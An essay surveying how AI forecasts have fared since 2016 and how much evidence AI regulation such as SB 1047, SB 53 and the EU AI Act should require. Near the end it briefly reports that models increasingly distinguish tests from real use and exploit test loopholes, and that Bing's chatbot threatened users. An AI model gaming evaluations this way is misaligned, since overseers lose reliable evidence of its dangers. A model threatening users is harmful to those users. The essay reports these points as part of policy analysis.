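A demonstration can mislead people as badly as an argument. In 1995 a minivan from Carnegie Mellon University steered itself for 98% of a drive from Pittsburgh to San Diego, while researchers on board worked the accelerator and brake. Most of the difficulty lay in the other 2%. A driverless car has to handle situations that arise once in many thousands of miles, and a single trip includes very few of them.

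Twenty years later the industry had better cars but made similar mistakes. Ford announced in 2016 that it would have a car without a steering wheel in commercial service by 2021. Elon Musk said the same year that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in 2019 he expected more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road the next year. None of this happened on time. Driverless service did come later, but only to places that Waymo, a sister company of Google, had prepared for. Waymo opened a fully driverless service to the public in part of Phoenix in October 2020, and by the spring of 2025 it was giving more than 250,000 paid rides a week in a few American cities.

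In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, because within five years, or perhaps ten, AI would read scans better than they did. By 2025 American hospitals were using hundreds of AI tools for medical images, yet radiology programmes were offering a record number of training posts. Hinton told the *New York Times* that year that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

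Even if AI had come to read scans as well as he predicted, that would not have been enough reason to stop training radiologists. They also talk to patients and other doctors, perform procedures and decide which scans to order, and cheaper readings can increase the demand for scans. Stopping training would also have been a poor precaution, because a new radiologist in the United States needs about five years of training after medical school. A country that closed its programmes in 2016 and later reopened them would have waited years for new radiologists.

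### The disputed alarm over GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could continue a piece of writing for several paragraphs. It released only a version less than a tenth of the full size, because it feared that people would use the program to produce misleading news, spam and abuse. Newspapers reported that OpenAI thought the program was too dangerous to release. In its announcement, OpenAI had been less dramatic and called the decision an experiment.

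OpenAI released larger versions in May and August. Also in August, two recent graduates of Brown University published their own copy of the full model. OpenAI released the original in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

Critics consider OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 a false alarm, and some thought at the time that withholding the model was a publicity stunt. The prevention paradox, in which a successful precaution makes the warning look mistaken, is a weak defense here. If withholding GPT-2 had prevented the harm, the harm should have followed once anybody could download the model, but no wave of machine-written propaganda came in the winter after its release.

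Defenders of the delay point out that OpenAI did not know this in February. The delay gave outside researchers time to test the program. A group at Cornell found that readers rated the full version's writing 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, barely above the 6.72 they gave the next smaller version, so the final release added little risk. The delay also gave companies some practice in deciding whether to publish a model, before they had one that was plainly dangerous.

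The warning about GPT-2 was a false alarm, but holding the model back for nine months was still defensible, because the burden was small and OpenAI could release the full model at any time. However, the delay gave later sceptics an easy example of an AI company calling its own product dangerous.

### Forecasters and benchmarks

After 2019 many forecasters made the opposite mistake. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, began a contest to predict AI models' scores on four benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions used to compare models. Professional forecasters competed for a $5,000 prize fund on each forecasting question. *AI Forecasting One Year In* (Steinhardt, 2022) compares their predictions for June 2022 with the results.

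| Benchmark | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH: competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU: exams from school to postgraduate level | 57.1% | About 68% |
| Something Something v2: recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10: images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

When the contest began, the best score on MATH was 6.9%. Steinhardt was surprised that the forecasters expected a score above 50% as early as 2025, but researchers reported one in 2022. They published it on the day of the contest's deadline, so the forecasts would have been much more accurate if the contest had closed a day earlier.

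The forecasters were not simply careless. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, about $2,500 to predict the MATH score in 2026. The group gave only about a one-in-four chance that the 2026 score would be higher than the one models reached in 2022. Steinhardt suspected that most AI researchers would have done even worse, but he based this only on conversations, including one with someone who called the benchmark pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

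A year later he had better evidence and partly changed his mind. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, ranked his own forecasts and those of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, above those of AI experts. The experts did better than superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting events of all kinds. He thought the experts had improved because they were now giving formal probabilities, with some money at stake, instead of informal remarks, which are what policymakers usually hear.

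The experts and superforecasters in his comparison came from a larger 2022 tournament, in which 169 people predicted risks to humanity and progress in several technologies. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they assigned to what happened in AI.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
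| The score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| The score on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The forecasters erred in the same direction on all four questions. A single surprise with a probability of 2.3% would have proved little on its own. Some of them also missed public evidence. In the first round, superforecasters gave only a 5% chance to a MATH score above 55% in 2024, although a Google model had just scored 50%. Steinhardt acknowledges that some may have run out of time.

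On the AI questions, the experts gave the actual outcomes two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did, because they predicted more progress. They also predicted more progress in climate technology, where this made them less accurate. Superforecasters expected clean hydrogen to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, nearly twice the superforecasters' figure, and the machines removed 0.01 million. Over all the questions that had come due, the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither beat a formula that just continued the current trend.

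Forecasts made closer to the event were much more accurate. By March 2025, the median forecast from the 21 people who had answered Metaculus' *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?* (2024) was December 2025. Companies reached that standard in July with models they had not yet released. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard problems, was 40% and the result was 40.7%. Forecasters were 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, and about 13 too low on simple computer tasks. They were too high on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software faults, where they expected 88% and the best model scored 81%. These errors were no longer all in the same direction, though forecasting one year ahead is much easier than forecasting three.

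The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a standing panel, which *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes as a series of monthly surveys. The second survey, reported in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), gathered answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. Many of the panel's questions concern 2030 or later, so nobody can grade the answers yet. They do show disagreement that a minister who heard only the median would miss. In the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median forecasts on a hard programming benchmark were low, but the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected AI to solve at least 60% of the problems by 2030.

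### A story about 2026, written in 2021

In the same month that Steinhardt's contest began, Daniel Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", a story that described the next five years of AI year by year. OpenAI did not hire him until about a year later, so he was reasoning from public evidence.

In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) went through Daniel Kokotajlo's story with him. Kokotajlo wrote it more than a year before ChatGPT was released. He expected companies to spend more than $100 million on training a model and to earn it back in 2023, which they did. He predicted that in 2025 developers would care less about making models bigger and more about letting them work longer before answering, with several copies checking one another. This fairly describes the reasoning models and AI agents that arrived. He also foresaw American restrictions on chip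 sales to China, but he expected them in 2024 and they came in 2022.

His predictions about society were less accurate. He predicted a flood of AI propaganda, far more censorship by AI, and an internet split by 2026 into separate systems for different political camps. He told Collier that these predictions were basically wrong, although he was unsure how much hidden influence there might be. He also expected new chip factories to relieve the chip shortage in 2024, but most were late and the shortage got worse. He did not always expect too much, though. He wrote that hundreds of millions of people would talk to chatbots in 2026, which he now thinks was far too low, and he predicted no effect on economic growth by then.

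Neither Kokotajlo nor Collier used a scoring rule, and Kokotajlo was assessing his own predictions. Scott Alexander wrote in *Introducing AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that a reader could mistake the story for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history", but he was by then Kokotajlo's co-author. The story is also a selected case, because it is famous for how much of it came true. Kokotajlo thinks he was lucky to get so many of the years right. Even so, the story was specific enough to be wrong about propaganda and chip factories.

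### "Situational Awareness"

Leopold Aschenbrenner published "Situational Awareness" in June 2024, two months after OpenAI dismissed him. He argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he described as AI able to do the work of an AI researcher, was "strikingly plausible" by 2027. He also predicted enormous data centres and a race with China that would end in a government-run AI project.

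When the essay was two years old, one grader reviewed eight of its main claims. The grader found three on track: the growth of computing power, the growth of investment (which had run ahead of the forecast) and models that outperformed college graduates at office work. The grader considered two others still open, AGI by 2027 and the government project, and thought it was too early to judge two claims about superintelligence.

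The grader marked the eighth prediction wrong. Aschenbrenner had expected that models anyone could download would fall behind, leaving the United States with a lasting lead. The best Chinese models of that kind were only three to six months behind the leading private ones. Readers objected that the leading models were still private, which would make the prediction at least partly right. The grader defended his broader reading because Aschenbrenner's advice to lock down the laboratories depended on it. Unlike most graders of forecasts, he also said that a gap of more than eighteen months lasting for two generations of models would change his verdict.

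Another reviewer had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to check the essay in March 2026. That review rated revenue as the clearest miss, because Aschenbrenner had expected sales at a rate of $100 billion a year by the middle of 2026 and the highest estimate was then $60 billion. A reader replied that being wrong by less than a factor of two, with months left, was hardly a failure. The two reviewers named different predictions as the worst, and both had relied on AI for much of the research.

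### "AI 2027" and its graders

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described month by month how AI systems might take over AI research and become superintelligent during 2027. Kokotajlo had left OpenAI the year before. The five authors have since explained that they considered 2027 the single most likely year, but that their median estimates were somewhat later. One of them has written that the scenario was faster than about 80% of the futures he considered likely. They did not claim that this would happen in 2027, so it would be a mistake to call the scenario a failed prediction if it doesn't.

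An early outside review, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), estimated that progress that autumn was about a month behind the AI 2027 scenario, but noted that these first predictions were the easiest to verify. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario more formally in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). For each numerical prediction, it estimated how fast AI was progressing relative to the scenario, with 100% meaning exactly on schedule. It put the overall pace at about 65%.

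That number depends on the averaging method. Seven of the fifteen predictions concerned computing power, where growth had mostly kept pace. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The authors averaged by category instead, because they were more interested in what AI could do than in how many chips it used. This made their own forecast look worse, which counts in their favour.

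Results on individual predictions varied widely. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue, at about $20 billion a year, slightly exceeded the scenario's $18 billion. Another important measure, from METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, is how long a software task can be, in human working time, before models start to fail at it. Progress on this measure was 66% as fast as in the scenario's original graph, but that graph contained an error. Progress was 104% as fast as the scenario's forecasting model had actually predicted.

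They then used the 65% to revise the dates. The scenario's decisive year runs from 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing by 0.65 gives about 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to the middle of 2029. Because they expected growth in computing power to slow down, they preferred a later range, from the middle of 2028 to the middle of 2030. This method assumes that events will follow the same path at a different speed, so it can't correct the forecast if something essential to the path turns out to be impossible.

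An independent tracker has followed 53 predictions from the scenario. About a year after publication, its maintainer counted 14 as confirmed, 3 as ahead of schedule, 10 as on track, 4 as behind, 13 as "emerging" and 9 as impossible to test yet. By his count, 27 were doing well, but the success rate depends heavily on which predictions are included. It is 51% for all 53, 61% without the 9 that could not be tested, and 87% without the 13 emerging ones as well.

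The maintainer also noticed that predicted events in security and government had tended to happen on time or early, while many predicted technical advances were late. His main example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that was finding serious software flaws on its own about a year before an AI does so in the scenario.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) graded the scenario again in August 2026, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, and put the pace at 70–90%. This is not directly comparable with the earlier 65%, because they had dropped the predictions for mid-2025 benchmarks, where progress had been slow, and for late-2025 computing power, where it had mostly kept up. Some of the worst misses again involved people and governments. The scenario said China would have merged its AI companies' projects into a national effort by then, but it had not. They named public attention as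 the biggest error, since the survey they had chosen to measure it showed no increase. They wondered whether they had picked the wrong survey, because AI seemed to them a much bigger topic than a year before. They may have, but almost any prediction can be made to look right if forecasters can change the measure afterwards.

### Forecasts made since 2025

Sceptics also made predictions for specific dates. In 2025, *My AI Predictions for 2027* forecast that AI would still not be producing important scientific breakthroughs at the end of 2027, except by accident. One of the scenario's authors replied that he agreed with this in the median case. By August 2026, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions in mathematics, and software had checked the proofs.

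In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra predicted what AI would be able to do that year in five areas. For each area she chose an easier task that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing and a harder one with about a 20% chance. Her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), gives her scores as of 13 August. AI had completed a Pokémon game and earned a perfect score at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad. It could probably produce a cheap visual novel, and she thought it had met the spirit of her prediction about a publishable mathematics paper. She was unsure whether it could organise a child's birthday party, and it was nowhere near able to plan a wedding for a hundred guests.

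Cotra had the impression that AI was reaching her milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted. Her probabilities implied about five successes out of ten by the end of December, and by the middle of August she could count two clear ones and two arguable ones. That fits her impression, but ten tasks are too few to measure speed. The contrast between the tasks is more informative. A computer can check a proof or a finished game at once, while planning a wedding involves caterers who don't reply and guests who change their minds. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports a similar surprise in programming, where AI seemed able to handle tasks about twenty times as long when success was easy and cheap to check, rather than the expected four times. Developers can train a model on millions of such tasks without paying anyone to mark the answers, which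 probably explains much of the gap.

Kokotajlo and Lifland, who worked on "AI 2027", have changed their forecasts a great deal. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo moved his median date for an AI that a company would choose to keep over its human programmers from late 2029 to the middle of 2028. By August, his median was November 2027. Eli Lifland's was then January 2030, with a range from the 10th to the 90th percentile of June 2027 to October 2070. A headline that gave only either man's median would leave out how uncertain he was.

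Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their dates again in November, after METR estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they calculated that AI's contribution was five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a large effect was below 4% even in the most aggressive version of their model. They now think AI that can replace all of a leading company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows the work.

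The reversal is striking because this was one of the scenario's weakest points in February. The newsletter Second Thoughts criticised the scenario for it, and one of the scenario's authors replied that the gap came mostly from a lower estimate of how much AI was helping at the start. Nobody measures this help directly, so much of the argument rests on estimates and what employees say about their own productivity.

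Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks people revised their views too quickly. He argues that Anthropic probably also gave its researchers more computing power for experiments, which would explain part of the acceleration. He also calculates, from OpenAI researchers' answers about what they would give up to keep the latest AI, that it makes them only about 1.3 times as fast, far less than Anthropic employees had reported. Faster AI research also need not lead to AI that outperforms people at everything, because data from other fields may be slow to collect. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists several other forecasters who had shortened their timelines, but they were reacting to the same report, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would be.

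Some insiders' predictions can soon be checked. Anthropic has forecast "powerful AI", roughly a system that outperforms Nobel Prize winners in most fields, by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* set out what would have to happen for the forecast to count as true, judged that unlikely, and gave the company some credit for making a prediction at all.

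### How far to discount the next warning

The record supports discounting some claims more than others. Insiders' dates deserve the most suspicion, because delays have ranged from a few months to several decades. But a likely delay is a weaker reason to wait than it seems. Suppose an insider warns of a danger in two years, and progress runs at 65% of the pace she expects. The danger arrives after 37 months. If the safeguard takes three years to build, a government that starts as soon as it is warned has only one month to spare.

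Claims about AI capability deserve less discounting than they used to, at least for tasks whose answers a computer can check. Since 2021, people who doubted such claims have underestimated progress more often than they have overestimated it, though SWE-bench is an exception. For work that depends on physical equipment or on many people's cooperation, it is still reasonable to expect delays like those in the past.

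Most warnings also predict how people will use an AI capability, and forecasters have often been wrong about this, but the listener can estimate that step separately. Suppose, for illustration, that a capability has an 80% chance of arriving within the next few years and a 30% chance of causing the predicted harm if it does. The warning then has a 24% chance of being right, which is too low for a precaution with an action threshold of 40% but far more than enough for one with a threshold of 2%. A listener who finds the prediction about society far-fetched has a reason to lower the 30% figure, but not the 80% figure.

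A forecaster's past success rate may not be a reliable substitute for these invented figures. The annual State of AI Report publishes every prediction it has made and grades its own results. Of 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. But these forecasts cover only the following year, and a hit rate of 48% could reflect good judgment on hard questions or poor judgment on easy ones.

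A forecaster's good record on short-term questions is also little help in judging their forecasts of catastrophe. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on questions that had already been settled and their estimates of long-term risks to humanity. When Collier asked Kokotajlo how much his success in predicting 2026 should raise her confidence in his darker forecasts, he answered, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either."

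## How much evidence AI regulation should need, 2023 to 2026

There is no record of past AI catastrophes to check forecasts against, so lawmakers have had to decide what else would justify acting. In March 2023, a week after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. The letter said that companies should develop such systems only once they were confident that the risks would be manageable, which would have put the burden of proof on the companies. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, but none of the leading laboratories paused.

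Two months later the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The statement gave no probability and named no precaution, which made it easy for people with different views to sign. The argument over proof began with legislation, which has to specify precautions.

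### California's bill and the governor's veto

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), written by state senator Scott Wiener, covered AI models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and $100 million to train. Before training such a model, a developer had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down promptly, and publish a safety protocol explaining how it would test for danger. From 2026, an outside auditor would check every year whether the developer was complying.

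The bill also prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". This meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a lightly supervised AI system doing something that would be a crime if a person did it. Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, described the bill as mostly requiring a company to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it. The ban on release went further, because it required someone to judge a danger that had not yet harmed anyone.

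Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it. NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, and its allies called the harms "entirely theoretical" in their *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) and pointed out that nobody had misused such a model to cause mass casualties. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, made a more careful case in a letter to Wiener, which the committee's Democrats published. She saw little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models but ample evidence of other harms, such as discrimination and non-consensual deepfakes, which the bill largely ignored. She also objected that the standard tests a developer would need to rule out critical harm did not exist yet.

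NetChoice was right about the facts, but they proved little. There would have been no mass casualties in 2024 if that year's models were too weak to help anyone build a weapon, even if those of 2027 would be strong enough. Lofgren's point about testing was stronger, because a company cannot reliably comply with a duty to assess a risk that nobody knows how to measure. But the lack of good tests was also a problem for her side, because it kept critics from supplying the evidence of danger she was asking for, just as it kept companies from showing that their models were safe.

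Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and rejected the idea that there was no problem to solve. He objected mainly that the bill selected models by size and cost. It would regulate a large model that might do nothing riskier than routine customer service, but not a small, specialised one that might be just as dangerous. He also wanted rules informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and capabilities.

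A trajectory analysis would study where capabilities are heading, so it could justify a law before anyone came to harm. But Newsom did not say what findings would have been enough. His warning about small models was also a prediction about something nobody had observed, and acting on it would have required a broader bill than the one he rejected. Wiener replied in a California State Senate press release that the governor had criticised the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He dismissed the suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis, and noted that the companies acknowledged the risks. Lofgren welcomed the veto and repeated that any framework for AI risk should rest on empirical data.

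### The narrower California law and the EU AI Act

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced an expert panel whose members, according to California Compute, included the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley. Its final report, in June 2025, accepted a wider range of evidence than the bill's opponents had, including modelling, simulation and historical comparison as well as observed harm. It said that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great damage. That comparison is of limited help, because physicists in 1940 had a sound theory of what uranium-235 would do, and no comparable theory exists for more capable AI models.

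The panel recommended that companies disclose more, accept outside testing and report incidents. Newsom signed a law along these lines, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto. It requires developers of the largest models to publish information about each new one and to report serious safety incidents to the state. The bigger developers must also publish a safety framework, and can be fined up to $1 million for not following it. SB 53 left out the vetoed bill's yearly audits, shutdown requirement and ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk.

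The European Union had already gone further with its AI Act, which came into force in August 2024. The Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models took effect a year later.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) | EU AI Act (in force 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Training computation that triggers the strictest rules** | More than 10^26 operations, costing over $100 million | More than 10^26 operations, by a company with revenue over $500 million | More than 10^25 operations |
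| **Main duties** | Safety protocol, shutdown capability, yearly audit, incident reports | Published safety framework and model reports, incident reports | Testing, reduction of systemic risks, security, incident reports |
| **Limit on release** | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | None | The European Commission can have a model restricted or withdrawn |

The EU AI Act defines systemic risk to include reasonably foreseeable effects as well as actual ones. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose systemic risk unless its developer successfully argues otherwise. The developer's duties can therefore apply before there has been a disaster or even a worrying test result.

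This involves two uncertain inferences, from computing power to capability and from capability to harm. European lawmakers also had some visible proof, because they added the rules on systemic risk during negotiations after the release of ChatGPT, when millions of people had seen what the new models could do. It is too soon to say whether the approach works, because the Commission's enforcement powers began only on 2 August 2026, according to the policy research group BISI's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

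### Whether an unreliable probability can justify a law

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make the most thorough argument against acting on predictions of extinction. They ask how a forecaster could justify a probability of extinction to a sceptic. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from the records of similar drivers, but there is no record of anything like human extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from giant asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to extrapolate. No comparable theory exists for AI, so forecasters have to rely on judgment, and their judgments differ enormously. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%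 among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. A quarter of the experts put it at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to read on the chart.

A forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't show that their estimate of a rare danger can be trusted. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability of an event and another who is identical except that they never give a probability below 1%. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million danger ten thousandfold, yet under a common scoring rule it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show that the first was better. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers. Forecasters who are unsure also have a reason to aim high, because giving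 a probability of zero to something that then happens can receive an infinitely bad score.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is partly about democracy. They say that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation they could reasonably accept, and that a forecaster's hunch is not enough. This matters most when a restriction burdens particular people, such as developers who would have to stop sharing their models openly. Narayanan and Kapoor still recommend policies that would be helpful on balance even if the risk were negligible, but they oppose restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk.

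One reader replied beneath the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk of extinction, it is also hard to be confident that restrictions would raise it. Another pointed out that an estimate of the risk does not show how far a given policy would reduce it, which is a problem for both sides.

The spread of the estimates matters less for some decisions than for others. For example, one precaution against extinction might be worth taking if the risk is at least 0.1%, a second at 2% and a third at 20%. The median superforecaster's estimate of 0.38% is enough to justify the first, and so is the 0.25% given by the AI expert at the 25th percentile. Even the 12% at the experts' 75th percentile is too low to justify the third. Whether a government listens to the typical expert or the typical superforecaster matters much only for the second. An official who rejects the first precaution is also relying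 on an estimate, that the risk is below 0.1%, which is no easier to justify to a sceptic.

Narayanan and Kapoor's standard, that a precaution must be worth having even if the risk is negligible, is too strict as a general rule because it would rule out fire insurance. But they are right that an enormous imagined loss is not enough to justify a precaution. There must also be some reason to believe the loss could happen, such as a plausible mechanism, test results that fit it, or warnings from experts who stand to lose by giving them.

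An unreliable probability is therefore a poor basis for a costly policy that would be hard to reverse, but it shouldn't stop a government from adopting a cheap one that it could drop the next year. However, the people most worried about extinction generally think that cheap measures, such as published reports, would do little to prevent it. If they are right, governments have to choose between adopting an expensive policy on weak evidence and leaving people with little or no protection.

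### Proof of marginal risk

Other critics leave extinction aside and ask about marginal risk, which is the risk AI adds to what existing tools, such as search engines, already make possible. The investor Martin Casado, whom Casper and colleagues quote, argued in 2024 that governments should depart from existing rules only once they understand the marginal risks of AI. This is reasonable, because if a terrorist can find instructions in a library, a law that stops a chatbot from providing the same instructions protects nobody and deprives students of a useful tool.

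SB 1047 already contained a test of this kind, since it did not count harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. But the bill would have applied the test to particular harms after it became law, while Casado wanted the evidence before any new law was passed.

Marginal risk is difficult to measure. Suppose that 5% of novices could complete a dangerous laboratory procedure with a search engine and 10% could do it with an AI model. A trial would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this doubling at the usual threshold for statistical significance. With 50 people in each group, it would miss the difference more than four times out of five. An official who reads that a small trial "found no significant effect" may conclude that the model is safe, even though the trial was too small to show that.

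The result also depends on what each new model is compared with. If each one makes an attack 20% more likely than the last one did, five models in a row will make it about two and a half times as likely, although no single release looks alarming. Comparing every model with the same baseline avoids this problem. SB 1047 did so by excluding the other large models it covered from the sources where an ordinary person might find the information.

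Some AI companies have acted without proof of marginal risk. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) record in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies took precautions because they could not show that their models were safe, whereas opponents of SB 1047 wanted to wait because no one had demonstrated the danger. The NASA managers similarly switched from requiring proof of safety to requiring proof of danger on the night before the Challenger launch. The companies had an easier choice than a legislator does, since they knew their own test results and could remove a safeguard at any time.

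### The evidence dilemma and rules that produce evidence

Bengio and colleagues wrote their report with guidance from more than 100 experts, including people nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. They say the evidence dilemma arises because AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. They warn that a government that acts too early may entrench measures that do not work. The report makes no policy recommendations.

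The severity of the dilemma depends partly on what governments do while they are uncertain. Casper and colleagues argue that governments should begin by requiring companies to produce evidence. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what a developer may do with an AI system, from process rules, which govern how the developer goes about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a nutrition label requirement is a process rule. They accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to delay substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules would improve the understanding.

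Casper and colleagues doubt that evidence will appear by itself. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong, so other developers could not learn from it. Companies also have legal reasons to avoid looking for dangers. They quote a legal guide's warning that an engineer's email about a possible defect may later help a plaintiff win a lawsuit. If companies avoid writing down dangers, few are likely to be documented even if many exist. Some harms are also harder to measure than others. Developers can easily find and remove a model's openly prejudiced statements, but subtler bias in its associations tends to remain, and policy based on the available evidence will neglect it.

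Their 15 goals for regulation include registering the most capable models, having outsiders assess the risks, monitoring how people use a model after its release, and reporting serious incidents. They also want courts to be able to compare a company's safety documents with those of its competitors. In February 2025 they checked seven jurisdictions against the list. The EU had fully adopted nine goals and partly adopted five. South Korea and China had each fully adopted three, while Canada, Britain and the United States had each adopted only one, a government institute for AI safety. Brazil had only proposals. The count doesn't measure whether the rules worked, and it predates SB 53.

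A computing threshold is easier to defend for a process rule than for a ban, because the developer of a harmless model that exceeds it only has to do some paperwork. Casper and colleagues consider this burden practically negligible compared with the risks. They are probably too optimistic, because although large companies already do much of this work, a threshold that nobody updates will eventually apply to small companies that don't. They also acknowledge that disclosure could lead to stricter laws later, but answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded people.

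*A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), by Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, argued that "highly committal" policies should meet a high standard of evidence. Casper and colleagues call its proposed milestones too vague to use and say that five of the authors had industry ties that it did not disclose. Those ties are a reason to check the argument, but not to reject it. The two sides were already close, since both were more cautious about rules that would be hard to reverse.

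The two positions have since moved closer. In 2025 Bommasani and colleagues called for evidence that is both credible and actionable. Standards for credible evidence vary between fields. Health officials rely heavily on randomised trials, while economic officials also use forecasts from theory. Evidence is actionable if it helps an official choose where to intervene. For example, even if AI made it easier to design a biological weapon, the best place to stop an attacker might still be the company that sells him the biological materials. Bommasani and colleagues asked governments to encourage testing before release, monitor harm afterwards, require more public disclosure and protect outside researchers from legal threats. Much of this is also on Casper and colleagues' list.

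People with very different expectations about AI now support such measures. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a summary of points on which researchers worldwide agree, recommends that policymakers set up transparency and reporting requirements that generate evidence. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor and colleagues, 2025), people who expect superintelligence soon and people who expect slower change agreed on transparency, independent audits and a government capacity to track AI progress.

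But reliable evidence about AI is getting harder to produce. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. A law that requires testing might then produce reassuring reports about a dangerous model. Process rules can also become a way to put off decisions if nobody has said which findings would lead to which actions. Triggers agreed in advance are meant to solve this problem.

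### The "missing quadrant"

By November 2026 two prominent critics of extinction forecasts were preparing to look for early warnings themselves. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation called STABL in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They classify opinion by whether people take seriously AI's power to transform society, and whether they take seriously the obstacles that slow its effects, such as regulation and the habits of organisations. They think many AI executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics both wrongly assume that superintelligence would remove the obstacles. Other people, in their view, see the obstacles clearly but want to protect existing institutions from change. Kapoor and colleagues want more work that takes both AI and the obstacles seriously.

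They plan to test regularly whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research, to get early warning of AI that improves itself. In their first results, expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers. A test like this could persuade people who distrust probabilities, because anyone can read the papers. But the warning might come late, because AI can speed up research a great deal by writing code and running experiments for human scientists, as METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests, long before it can write a good paper alone.

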